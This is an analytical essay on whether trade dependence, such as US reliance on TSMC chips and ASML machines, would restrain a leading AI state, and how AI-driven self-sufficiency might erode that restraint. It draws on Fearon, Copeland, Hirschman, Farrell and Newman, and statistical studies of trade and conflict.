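# Economic interdependence as a restraint on a dominant AI state

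## What the restraint is and why AI might remove it

Countries are economically interdependent when ending trade between them would be costly for each. Writers on international politics have long argued that this restrains governments, because a state that depends on others as suppliers or customers has a reason to stay at peace with them. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because one country could gain far more power from the technology than any other while still buying essential goods abroad.

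The United States is the obvious example. American companies design the chips that train and run the most capable AI systems, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. TSMC prints their finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could therefore seriously harm the American AI industry by stopping exports of those machines or chips. An American president who wanted to coerce either government, or drop an agreement with it, would have to take that harm into account.

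A leading AI state, or leader, is a country whose companies or government hold the most capable AI systems and the most compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs them. The United States is in this position. A leader's partners are the countries that supply it or buy from it, whether or not they are friendly. China is both a partner of the United States and its chief rival in AI.

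### What a cut-off costs

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a country suffers from a change abroad before it changes its own policies, and vulnerability is how much it still suffers after it has adjusted. A country that buys all its T-shirts from one neighbour is sensitive to an export ban, because its shops will run short for a season, but it is hardly vulnerable, because dozens of other countries make them. A country that buys its most advanced chipmaking machines from ASML is vulnerable, because no other company sells them and a competitor would need years to build one that worked.

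Two quantities make this more exact. Substitution time is how long a state needs to replace a foreign supply, at home or elsewhere. Exit cost is the total the state loses before the replacement is in place, whether the state or its partner cut the trade tie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cut-off initially costs the leader $200 billion a year, and that the loss falls steadily to zero over five years as new factories open. The exit cost is then $500 billion. If the leader could open the same factories in one year, the exit cost would be $100 billion, though the initial loss would still be $200 billion a year.

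A chokepoint is an input with one or very few suppliers and no quick replacement, so whoever controls it can do harm by withholding it. A large market share alone does not make a chokepoint. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), it also depends on the cost of switching suppliers, the months a buyer needs to test and approve a new one, existing stocks and the time it takes to build a plant. The paper also describes mutual dependence. The United States is home to many of the leading firms in chip design, software, equipment and cloud computing, yet it relies heavily on Asia for fabrication, memory and packaging. Taiwan's chip plants need foreign equipment, software, materials and customers. Threats to supply weaken a chokepoint over the years, because they drive the victim to stockpile, subsidise and invent substitutes.

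The end point of this process is autarky, meaning full or partial economic self-sufficiency. No country is close to it in advanced chips. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country trying to make semiconductors entirely by itself would suffer a massive short-term loss of productivity. It says the United States would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could produce more chips.

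The restraint is the exit cost a government expects if it coerces a partner or breaks an agreement. Scholars dispute whether governments make this calculation, and some think that dependence provokes them or gives them a means of coercion. The case for wanting such a restraint starts from the trouble powerful states have making credible promises.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may know each other's strength but be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain. The second reason, called the commitment problem, is most severe when one side is gaining power.

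Fearon's model has two states, A and B, which divide a stake again and again, period after period. In each period A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war gets its way from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ now and will rise to p₂ in the next period, where it stays. No court or police force stands above the two, so from the second period on A will demand exactly as much as leaves B barely unwilling to fight, whatever A promised earlier. B can see this coming. The most that A can do to buy B off is to hand over the whole of the present stake, and that may be too little. B attacks at once if

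δp₂ − p₁ > C_B(1 − δ)²

where C_B is B's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the states value the next period relative to this one.

An example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the stake is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. War costs B 1, and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 90%. Fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to B. Waiting is worth at most 1, because B can get the whole stake this year but nothing afterwards. A later war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to B, so A could then take everything.

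Nobody in this case is greedy or mistaken. Fearon's point is that B, the declining state, fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even though it does not expect an invasion. Fearon gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an economic example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had held Kuwait's oil, and perhaps Saudi Arabia's, it would have had considerable bargaining power over a country that ran on oil. On this reading, the United States fought the war to prevent that.

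A bargain over AI would have the same structure. In a newsletter post, Forethought imagines a deal between the United States and the middle powers, which are rich or industrially strong countries without frontier AI of their own, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The middle powers would go on supplying the United States with chips, and the United States would go on giving them access to frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. If Washington changes its mind after it has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, a threat to withhold chips may not hold it to the deal, because by then it may not need them.

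Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might reassure its adversaries in advance, and call the difficulty of doing so the power shift problem. Public promises bind a government because it can be punished for breaking them, but voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and foreign governments can punish only a state that still has to deal with them. Sums that look enormous today may look trivial after a burst of AI-driven growth. Spending money up front to prove good intentions does not help much either, because an aggressive government would willingly spend it and break its word later. Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that the leading state suffers only if it breaks its word and that outweigh what it would gain.

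Trade dependence seems to provide a penalty of that kind, and it already exists. A partner that controls a chokepoint does not have to rely on assurances, because it can impose the penalty itself as soon as the promise is broken. Countries facing a fast-rising leader would therefore want it to keep depending on them. The restraint might not have to be permanent. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may expect to catch up, in which case they need reassurance only until they do.

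### The lapse argument

The trouble is that AI may wear away the dependence as well as the promise. The argument goes in steps.

1. AI systems take over the research that people now do, and machines under their direction take over more and more of mining, manufacturing and farming.
2. The leader can then develop and make at home much of what it used to buy abroad, so its substitution times shorten.
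3. Its exit cost falls, and a partner's threat to stop trading frightens it less.
4. Over the same years its military and economic lead widens, so that coercion becomes easier and possibly more rewarding.
5. The restraint is therefore weakest when the leader is strongest, and whatever promises depended on it lapse.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, give the plainest version of the first three steps. In their scenario, robots increasingly automate mining, manufacturing, agriculture and defence, cheap solar power reduces the need to import energy, and states rely less on foreign trade. Governments sometimes choose self-sufficiency even where importing would be cheaper, because they value sovereignty. Each state comes to see the others as expendable and expects them to see it the same way, so trade diplomacy weakens and preparation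 for war increases. The scenario ends with automated armies and the death of almost everyone. It is one of several in the paper and includes no estimate of how fast trade would shrink. It also has many states becoming self-sufficient at once, and the situation would be more lopsided if a single leader became self-sufficient while other countries still needed it.

A forum essay of 1 January 2026, *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order*, argues that AGI could make one country so much more productive than others that they would have little left to offer it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. The leading country would lose the gains from trade, and with them its reason to uphold international rules. The essay applies the same reasoning within countries, where workers would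 lose their influence over governments once nobody needed their labour. The author calls the whole argument fairly speculative. In textbook trade theory, however, a country gains from trading even with a partner that is worse at producing everything, as long as their relative costs differ. The essay's conclusion therefore follows only if those gains become small compared with what the leading country could make alone or take by force.

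Another forum essay, *AGI and War*, gives a reason why they might. Conquest brings poor returns at present because most of a country's wealth lies in its people, who are hard to control and easy to trade with. The United States could perhaps occupy Mexico, but it would destroy much of what makes Mexico valuable and lose an important trading partner. Once AGI makes labour cheap, land and raw materials become the expensive resources, and an army can seize those. On this view, AI reduces what a state loses by breaking with a partner and increases what it can gain.

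There are substantial objections to the lapse argument, some from people who take it seriously. Automating research is a long way from automating supply. Forethought expects AI's cognitive work to be most valuable in combination with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States, so it tentatively expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place abroad. The leader would then trade more than before. A chip cut-off would also do more damage, because each chip would be doing more valuable work. In terms of the invented figures above, AI may shorten the five years, but it may first raise the $200 billion, so the restraint could strengthen for some time before it weakened.

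But a leader could accept the loss of trade before it is self-sufficient. Forethought also argues that if an economy were doubling every year, or faster, the damage from cutting ties would pass so quickly that a government might consider it minor compared with dominance. That argument depends on growth rates no country has come near. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' answer, which is that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change an economy. How long the lead lasts matters just as much. RAND, the American policy research organisation, uses the phrase "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that compounds through deployment and reinvestment until rivals can no longer catch up. A lesser lead may end while the leader still depends on trade.

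Partners may not be able to tell which of these situations they are in. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so they will disagree about who is ahead and by how much. This matters well before any lapse occurs. By Fearon's logic, a government that believes its leverage is about to expire has a reason to use it now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum essay that applies Fearon to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. An embargo would be a milder way of acting early.

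### The lead in late 2026

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on). Nearly everyone else rents access over the internet. The United States is ahead of China. Its companies make the strongest public models, while the best Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are some months behind. The lead is short, and Forethought thinks it is unclear which country would reach superintelligence first or win the industrial build-up afterwards. Because the race is close, the United States wants the middle powers' help against China, which gives them some leverage. Forethought expects that leverage to shrink the longer they wait.

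No leader in AI has yet shed its dependence on the rest of the world, so the evidence on whether one could, and what it would do next, is indirect. Theories of trade and conflict, statistical studies, and the histories of 1914 and of Japan's oil supply in 1941 bear on whether exit costs restrain governments. Recent disputes, including those over rare earths and Greenland, show how governments now use and respond to economic threats. Figures on imported chip inputs, foreign-born researchers and overseas sales help indicate the size of the American exit cost. Substitution time is harder to estimate, and the best guides are the records of countries that have tried to replace imports and models of how fast automated industry might grow. The exit cost can then be compared with estimates of what an AI lead would be worth.

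## Why trade might prevent, provoke or arm a conflict

The cost of breaking economic ties restrains a government only if the government recognizes that cost and holds back because of it. Political scientists disagree about whether governments do, and their theories lead to different predictions for a leading state whose AI gradually reduces its dependence on its partners while they continue to depend on it.

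### Trade as something to lose

Montesquieu and Adam Smith connected commerce with peace in the eighteenth century, and Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* popularized the idea shortly before the First World War. The theory, known as the commercial peace, holds that trade makes war and coercion less likely because it makes both countries richer and war interrupts it. On this view, a government that knows this counts the lost trade as an opportunity cost of fighting, so it accepts settlements it would otherwise refuse.

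Angell, and later Richard Rosecrance in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1985), added that conquest is no longer profitable. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, explains why with the example of workers in knowledge industries. Nobody can force them to be creative, so a conqueror who coerced them would destroy what made the country worth taking. *AGI and War* predicts that cheap machine labour will undo this part of the argument.

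Big wars are so expensive that the lost trade may also be too small to affect a decision to fight. Gartzke finds that in fewer than 4 per cent of pairs of countries since 1945 was trade between the two large enough to fundamentally change the cost of a serious military dispute. This is a strong objection to the commercial peace as a theory of war, but a weaker one to the claim that trade restrains coercion. A leading state that threatens tariffs or breaks an agreement loses no soldiers, so trade may be most of what it stands to lose.

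A country with many trading partners also loses less by breaking with one of them. In *On Economic Interdependence and War*, Morelli and Sonno (2017) measure two countries' dependence on each other as their imports from each other divided by their total imports. A leading state could lower that ratio without AI by spreading its purchases across more countries.

On this theory, a leader that needs its partners less has less reason to hold back, while its partners have as much reason as before. This need not lead to war, because the partners may give way.

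### Trade as a way to show resolve

In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) accept that trading states fight less but doubt that opportunity costs are the reason. They build on Fearon's point that governments can hide how much loss they would accept in a war.

Suppose two states, A and B, compete for $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war costs each of them $20, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Now suppose that B's cost could be anything from $0 to $40 and only B knows it. If the cost is high, B will accept a smaller share rather than fight, so A can demand more. B therefore has a reason to pretend that its cost is low. A knows this and discounts what B tells it. Sometimes B's cost really is low, A demands too much, and they fight.

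The example can be extended to a leader whose dependence is shrinking. Let A be the leader, and let it make one take-it-or-leave-it demand for x dollars. Every cost between $0 and $40 is equally likely for B, which fights if its cost is below x − 50. A's expected return is then

[x(90 − x) + 30(x − 50)] / 40

where 30 is what war is worth to A. The return is highest at x = 60, and at that demand the chance of war is 25%. Suppose that half of A's $20 cost was lost trade, and that AI removes it. War is now worth $40 to A, so 40 replaces 30 in the formula. A's best demand rises to $65 and the chance of war to 37.5%. The leader asks for more and runs a greater risk of a fight. In this version of the game, opportunity costs matter more than Gartzke and colleagues allow. They concede only that such costs may occasionally deter minor contests.

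In their view, trade mainly gives governments a way to prove their resolve without fighting. Cutting off profitable trade is more convincing than a statement of resolve, because a government that cared little about the dispute would not accept the loss. Capital markets may show resolve better than trade does. States sometimes keep trading with an enemy, but investors who fear violence move their money or charge more for it, so making a threat costs a government money.

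A leader that no longer needed a partner's goods could not prove its resolve this way, because it would lose nothing by ending the trade. To convince a doubtful partner, it might have to take a step that was still expensive, such as moving troops. Foreign capital could preserve the signal for longer, since a country that makes its own chips may still have borrowed abroad to build the factories.

This account is incomplete, however, because Gartzke and colleagues deliberately set aside the commitment problem, which a fast-rising leader creates. A partner could learn how determined the leader is today and still be unable to limit what it demands in five years.

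### Dependence as a danger

Realists hold that states must look to their own security because no authority stands above them, so they regard dependence as a danger. In *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Snyder (2015) summarises their view that interdependence is another word for vulnerability, and that states may try to escape it by seizing the resources and markets they need. Kenneth Waltz argued that states try either to control what they depend on or to depend on it less, and used this to explain both imperial expansion and drives for self-sufficiency. John Mearsheimer takes a harsher view, expecting great powers to take as much power as they safely can because no government can be sure of another's intentions.

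The case for seizing a source of supply depends on control being cheaper and safer than trade. That is much less plausible for chips than it was for oilfields and farmland, since an army that captured a TSMC plant would still need the plant's foreign suppliers and the cooperation of its engineers. Realists should therefore expect a leading AI state that depends on foreign chips to try to make its own, even where importing is cheaper. AI would let it do so faster.

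Realist arguments differ on how the leader would behave once it was self-sufficient. Waltz's implies that it would have one less reason to seize anything abroad, so the dangerous years are those when it is already powerful but still dependent on others. Mearsheimer's implies that it would use its freedom from reprisals to extend its dominance. Neither gives a reason to think that dependence had been restraining the leader.

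### Expectations of future trade

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) tries to explain why both camps are sometimes right. In his trade expectations theory, dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect trade to continue. He defended the theory against three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016).

In Copeland's example, states X and Y each produce 100 units without trade. Trade raises Y's output to 110, but Y specialises in order to trade, so its output falls to 85 if X later cuts it off. Liberals count only the 10 units Y gained, and realists count only the 15 units it would fall below its original 100. Copeland adds the two and puts Y's dependence at 25. X gains 7 units from trade and would fall to 95 if trade were cut off, so its dependence is 12.

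Y's choice depends on whether it expects trade to last. To add a number to Copeland's, suppose that using force to secure its markets would leave Y with 90 units after the costs of fighting. Y then prefers peace as long as it thinks trade has a better than 20% chance of lasting, because 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 85 = 90. Current trade matters only as evidence about future trade. Copeland thinks that Germany before 1914 traded heavily but expected to be shut out.

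If AI raised X's output without trade from 95 towards 107 while Y's figures stayed the same, X would soon lose nothing by cutting Y off. Y can see this, so it lowers its estimate of the chance that trade will last. If that estimate falls below 20%, Y has a reason to act, even though its trade is as large as ever. It might withhold its own exports while they still matter, or side with a rival. Copeland expects great powers to try diplomacy before force, but on this theory the danger comes first from the partner, before the leader has broken any promise.

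The same reasoning applies to the leader until its own factories are ready. If it expects its partners to cut off supplies while they still can, it has a motive to secure those supplies early.

Copeland's theory also allows for a better outcome, in which the less dependent state often keeps trading even though its partner gains more, because trade gives it leverage and secures the partner's cooperation. Richard Maass, one of the reviewers, asks why any state would do this if the partner could later grow strong enough to ignore the leverage. Copeland replies that the partner may never catch up. A leader far ahead in AI would have little fear of being overtaken, so it might keep trade open as a low-risk precaution. But City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy* quotes a later version of the theory in which states soften their policies when they expect continued trade to increase their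 long-term economic power. A government that attributed its growth to its own data centres would not expect trade to have that effect.

Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, objects that Copeland never settles how far ahead governments look. In the model they value the distant future as much as the present. Shea adds that Y would not stay at 85 for good, because it could stop specialising and work its way back to 100. Copeland answers that rivals would keep growing in the meantime. If Y took five years to recover and its neighbours had reached 115, 120 and 130 by then, it would have fallen behind them and be less secure. Fast AI growth would strengthen this answer. If X doubled its output in those five years, Y would be less than half X's size when it got back to 100.

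Gartzke's more basic objection is that if governments act on the trade they expect, their beliefs cause the war or the peace, and Copeland explains too little about where those beliefs come from. Two governments could fight because their forecasts conflict, even when continued trade would have benefited both. This is a particular worry with AI, since outsiders cannot easily tell how soon a leading state will be able to do without them. Gartzke also doubts that looking ahead removes the realists' worry about relative power. If both sides foresee that trade will strengthen one more than the other, the side that gains less will dislike the trade however long it is going to last.

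The evidence for the theory is lopsided too. Copeland examined forty periods of great-power history between 1790 and 1991 and concluded that his theory helps explain 65% of them, against 28% for economic realism and 7% for the liberal argument. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer, points out that nearly all of these periods ended in a crisis or a war. They leave out relations between the United States and Britain after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, so the method could not detect whether trade helped keep that peace. Morelli and Sonno make the same complaint. Snyder praises the historical research but thinks the book leaves open how to develop and test the theory further.

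### Influence over the side that needs the trade more

Copeland focuses on the more dependent state because he thinks its behaviour decides whether there is a war. Fordham objects that the less dependent state also has choices, and may use its advantage to press for concessions until the other side fights back.

Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a state that can stop trading with another has power over it, and that this power is greater the more the other side gains from the trade and the longer it would need to adjust. Dependence can be very unequal. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany could threaten to stop buying Bulgarian goods, and Bulgaria had no credible threat to make in return. Bulgarian exporters also had a reason to urge their own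 government to stay on good terms with Berlin.

In Copeland's example, Y's dependence is 25 and X's is 12, so by Hirschman's reasoning X has influence over Y. If AI reduces X's dependence to zero, X's influence grows even though the trade between them stays the same. A government that tracked only the volume of trade would miss the shift.

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to build up stocks and shifts its purchases to reliable partners, so that foreigners have less power over it. An essay on interest.co.nz gives rare-earth stockpiles and drives for semiconductor self-sufficiency as current examples. A leading state can use imports to prepare to do without them. Each chipmaking machine that an American factory buys from ASML makes it more reliant on the Netherlands for spare parts and service, but also helps the United States produce chips that it now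 buys from Taiwan.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Hirschman analysed trade between pairs of countries, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at the networks that connect all of them. Businesses prefer to join networks that many others already use, so payments, data and some supply chains end up running through a few heavily connected hubs. Nobody designed these hubs as weapons. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, began in the 1970s as a faster way for banks to send each other payment instructions, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

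A state with legal or physical power over a network hub can exploit it in two ways. It can read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or it can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor's position in a network gives it a bargaining advantage over others.

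A state can exploit a hub only if it also has laws and agencies that can make the companies involved obey. Farrell and Newman test this by comparing finance with the internet. The United States and its European allies could obtain SWIFT's data and cut off its users, as long as they agreed. On the internet, American agencies could spy through American companies, but the government lacked the legal means to make those companies exclude other countries. Oil, by contrast, has many sellers and no single point of control.

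The same conditions apply to a leader's partners. The Dutch government can stop ASML's exports alone, but partners whose products have substitutes in other countries would have to act together, which is harder. The European Union could control SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously.

When governments use economic weapons, others learn to defend themselves and look for weapons of their own. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. The United States is vulnerable to the same treatment because its companies also buy through hubs that other governments control. Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) argues that other powers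 are now doing to the United States what it has long done to them. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that even the great powers feel increasingly insecure.

Farrell and Newman expect a state's exposure to chokepoints to depend on how self-sufficient it is. By that argument, if AI made the leading state self-sufficient, its partners could no longer use chokepoints against it, but it could still use its own hubs against them. AI services might also become a new hub. A company that runs a frontier model for foreign customers can see what they ask the model and can refuse to serve them, so a government with the right legal powers could use the company to watch those customers and cut them off.

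A leader that used this power to coerce its allies too often, however, would push them to leave its hubs. Farrell and Newman think that users stay with a hub until the disadvantages outweigh the benefits, and that US allies are the most likely to build alternatives because they control, or could control, important hubs themselves. But replacing a hub takes years, and by the time the allies had finished, the leader might no longer need them.

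### What theory cannot settle

Most of these writers would expect a leader to press its partners harder once it no longer needed them. They disagree about whether anything was holding it back before, and about which side would use force first. These disagreements depend on facts, so better reasoning will not resolve them.

Whether trade restrains a government depends partly on whether the government feels the losses from ending it. Fordham points out that the gains from trade go mainly to private companies and investors, so their interests have to reach the government somehow. In some countries that might happen through lobbying, in others through tax revenue or the needs of the armed forces. Some domestic groups profit when trade stops and may push to stop it. Cutting trade ties could cost the United States a great deal and still restrain a president very little, if the people who would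 bear the losses had no influence over him.

How much weight leaders give the future also matters. A government that cares mostly about the next election will discount both a chip shortage three years away and the gains from dominance ten years away, so a short horizon does not clearly favour restraint or coercion.

*The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, a statistical study of global data from 1962 to 2014, finds that more trade made conflict less likely and less intense. No state in those years had AI that could replace the full range of goods it bought from its partners, so studies like this are better evidence about whether trade restrains conflict than about what happens when that restraint lapses.

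## What statistical studies find about trade and war

Most statistical tests of the commercial peace use data on every pair of countries in every year, recording how much each pair traded and whether it had a military dispute. A world of 100 countries supplies 4,950 observations a year. A regression estimates how the chance of a dispute varies with trade, holding constant other influences such as distance and alliances.

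The Correlates of War project, which publishes most of the conflict data, grades disputes from 1 to 5. Moving troops to a border is a display of force (level 3), a blockade is a use of force (level 4), and a conflict that kills at least 1,000 soldiers is a war (level 5). States have fought only about 100 wars by that standard since 1815, too few for reliable estimates, so researchers usually count levels 3 to 5 together. The scale leaves out tariffs, export bans and broken agreements. A leading AI state would be more likely to use those against the Netherlands or Japan than to send troops, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how it would behave.

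### Why the early studies disagreed

In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries that traded more relative to GDP had fewer disputes between 1950 and 1985. Their later work on 1885 to 1992 reached the same conclusion. They measured each country's dependence as its trade with the other divided by its own GDP. Their main measure gives each pair the lower of the two ratios, because the less dependent state is freer to use force. A dominant AI state that replaced its imports with domestic production would therefore lower the pair's score, even if its partner relied on it as much as ever.

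Katherine Barbieri found, beginning with a 1996 article on 1870 to 1938, that trade could raise the risk of conflict. Morelli and Sonno attribute the disagreement among studies mainly to measurement. Barbieri divided the trade between two countries by each country's total trade. If B accounts for 40% of A's trade and A for 10% of B's, the importance of the relationship, which Barbieri calls salience, is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. Its symmetry is 1 − (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.7, and its interdependence is the product of the two, 0.14. Barbieri found more disputes where salience and interdependence were high, and fewer where dependence was symmetrical.

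The two approaches can disagree about how dependent a country is. If a country's total trade is 4% of its GDP and half of that is with one neighbour, it is heavily dependent on the neighbour by Barbieri's measure and hardly dependent at all by Oneal and Russett's. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) point out in *Make Trade Not War?* that Barbieri also left out distance. Neighbours trade more and also quarrel more, so a regression without distance can make trade look dangerous, which weakens Barbieri's finding that trade raises the risk of conflict.

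Morelli and Sonno cite work by Håvard Hegre and Michael Mousseau, who found that trade reduces conflict between countries when both are highly developed. That describes the United States and most of the middle powers, though such countries rarely come near to fighting each other anyway. Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) shifted attention from trade to finance and development. Pairs of countries had fewer disputes if they were economically developed, had open capital markets and had similar foreign policy goals, and these factors accounted for the peace that others had credited to democracy. The finding on capital markets supports the idea that foreign capital could still restrain a leading state that no longer needed foreign goods.

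### Whether peace causes the trade

Countries that expect to fight tend not to trade. Gartzke gives the example of the Cold War, when the United States worked hard to keep Western merchants from trading with the Soviet Union. A regression on such data would link low trade to hostility, even though the hostility came first.

In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to separate trade's effect on conflict from conflict's effect on trade by estimating an equation for each at the same time. They found that conflict reduced trade, but trade no longer reduced conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that the size of two countries and the distance between them affect both conflict and trade, so both equations must fully account for them. When they reanalysed the data this way, they again found that trade reduced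 conflict. They also thought the earlier result odd, because if conflict damages trade, a rational government should consider that damage before it fights.

Fighting damages trade. Martin and colleagues estimate that a military dispute cuts trade between the two countries by more than 35%, and that trade takes about 17 years to return to normal. Trade also seems to fall in the three years before a dispute, although that result depends on which country they use as a benchmark. To limit how much these declines distort their results, they compare each year's disputes with trade four years earlier.

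A better way to test whether trade reduces conflict is to find something that changes trade but has no other connection with conflict. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, by Feng, Huang, Li and Meissner, uses improvements in air transport relative to shipping. Cheaper air freight should increase trade most between countries where ships have to make a long detour, and manufacturers did not improve aircraft to ease tensions between particular countries. The finding that trade makes conflict less likely and less intense is therefore harder to dismiss as reverse causation. Goods that travel by air also tend to be light and valuable, so this trade is more like the trade in chips than the trade in grain.

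Trade may also reduce the risk of war before any military dispute is likely. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study which found that more trade between two countries made their governments less likely to regard each other as threatening enemies. If so, studies that look only at countries already in a crisis will miss some of the effect.

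### Partners that are easy to replace

Martin and colleagues separate a country's trade with one partner from its trade with everyone else. In their model, as in the account by Gartzke and colleagues, governments bargain without knowing how well the other side expects to do in a war. The more a country imports from the other side, the more it would lose in a war, which makes a settlement more likely. Imports from third countries reduce that loss.

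For two countries of equal size, the chance that a dispute escalates is

P = 1 − (L / V)²

where V measures how much private information each government has, and L is the expected loss from war:

L = σλ/(σ − 1) + τ₁b − [λ/(σ − 1) − τ₂]m

Here b is imports from the other country and m is imports from everyone else, both as shares of income. War destroys a share λ of each side's productive capacity and raises the cost of trading with the enemy by τ₁ and with others by τ₂. The number σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one product for another.

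With σ = 8, which is typical of estimates for traded goods, and invented values for the other parameters (λ = 5%, τ₁ = 30%, τ₂ = 0 and V = 0.1), a country that imports 2% of its income from its opponent and 20% from everyone else has a 62% chance of escalation once a dispute has begun. If it buys the 2% from third countries instead, the chance rises to 69%. If it makes everything at home, the chance is 67%. In the model, automating production at home therefore has nearly the same effect as finding other suppliers, because either ends the country's dependence on imports from its opponent.

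Escalation becomes only slightly more likely in this example because most of the loss is war damage. A leader that used tariffs instead would lose only the trade term, 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% of income, and would lose nothing once it stopped buying from the partner. When extended to economic coercion in this way, the model supports the lapse argument more strongly than it does for war.

Martin and colleagues tested the prediction on 223,788 observations from 1950 to 2000, of which 1,223, or 0.55%, involved a dispute of level 3 or higher. They then used the estimates to ask how likely disputes would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, the yearly chances are:

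| Trade assumed for 2000 | Chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Actual trade | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalisation therefore raised the risk for these neighbours by about a fifth, roughly as much as erasing 20 years of peaceful relations would have. Trade between neighbours more than doubled relative to GDP for the typical pair, but this reduced the risk only slightly. Growth in their trade with the rest of the world raised it by more.

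The effects are extremely small for countries more than 2,000 km apart, because distant countries have fewer borders and minorities to quarrel over. The United States is much farther than that from the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, so the study is weak evidence about an American attack on any of them. It is stronger evidence about what China might do to its neighbours.

The finding that trade between two countries lowers their risk of conflict is less secure than the finding that trade with everyone else raises it. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time, trade between the two no longer had a clear effect, while trade with everyone else still raised the risk. They attribute this to unreliable trade figures for countries in conflict. The effect returned when they used outside influences on trade, such as European tariff cuts for poor countries, to isolate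 the effect of trade itself. But this method required excluding every country that had given such tariff preferences, including the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union. The estimates that best support trade as a restraint therefore omit the leader and most of the middle powers.

A dispute also had little effect on the two countries' trade with others. Their exports to third countries did not fall significantly, and their imports from them fell by about 5% at most. A leader that coerced one partner might therefore expect the others to keep trading with it, unless they had agreed in advance to act together.

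### Goods that are hard to replace

In this model, one country's goods can stand in for another's. Martin and colleagues warn that the result might reverse for inputs that a manufacturer needs in combination. A chip plant that loses access to ASML's machines cannot make up for the loss by buying more Japanese chemicals. For such goods, trade with third countries might leave a country just as vulnerable, or more so. Martin and colleagues left this question for later research.

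Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that supplying goods nobody can replace deters war, however small the trade in them. Russia's large trade with Europe did not stop it from invading Ukraine, and after 2022 it sold its energy elsewhere without great difficulty. Oil, gas and farmland are also useful to an invader, whereas a captured TSMC plant would still need its foreign suppliers. By this argument, a country that sells $1 billion of irreplaceable lenses for chipmaking machines is safer than one that sells $10 billion of ordinary steel.

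The essay's evidence comes from the academic article it is based on, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which uses qualitative comparative analysis to examine whether international crises escalated. In this method, the researcher records which conditions held in each case and looks for combinations that regularly go with an outcome. The method suits cases where several conditions must occur together, but it does not estimate how much a given amount of supply-chain trade lowers the risk of escalation. The article finds that complex global supply chains generally promote peace, and that bringing production home can unintentionally harm it. It uses the chip industry to illustrate the mechanism.

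Intricate international supply chains became common only recently, so few of the crises in the historical record could have tested whether they prevent war. The chip case doesn't fill this gap, because although nobody has fought over Taiwan's chip plants, other things might explain that, including American military power. Pham and Scholten add that their mechanism is most effective against full-scale war, though they think it could also work against a blockade or other pressure short of war if governments made clear in advance what would trigger retaliation.

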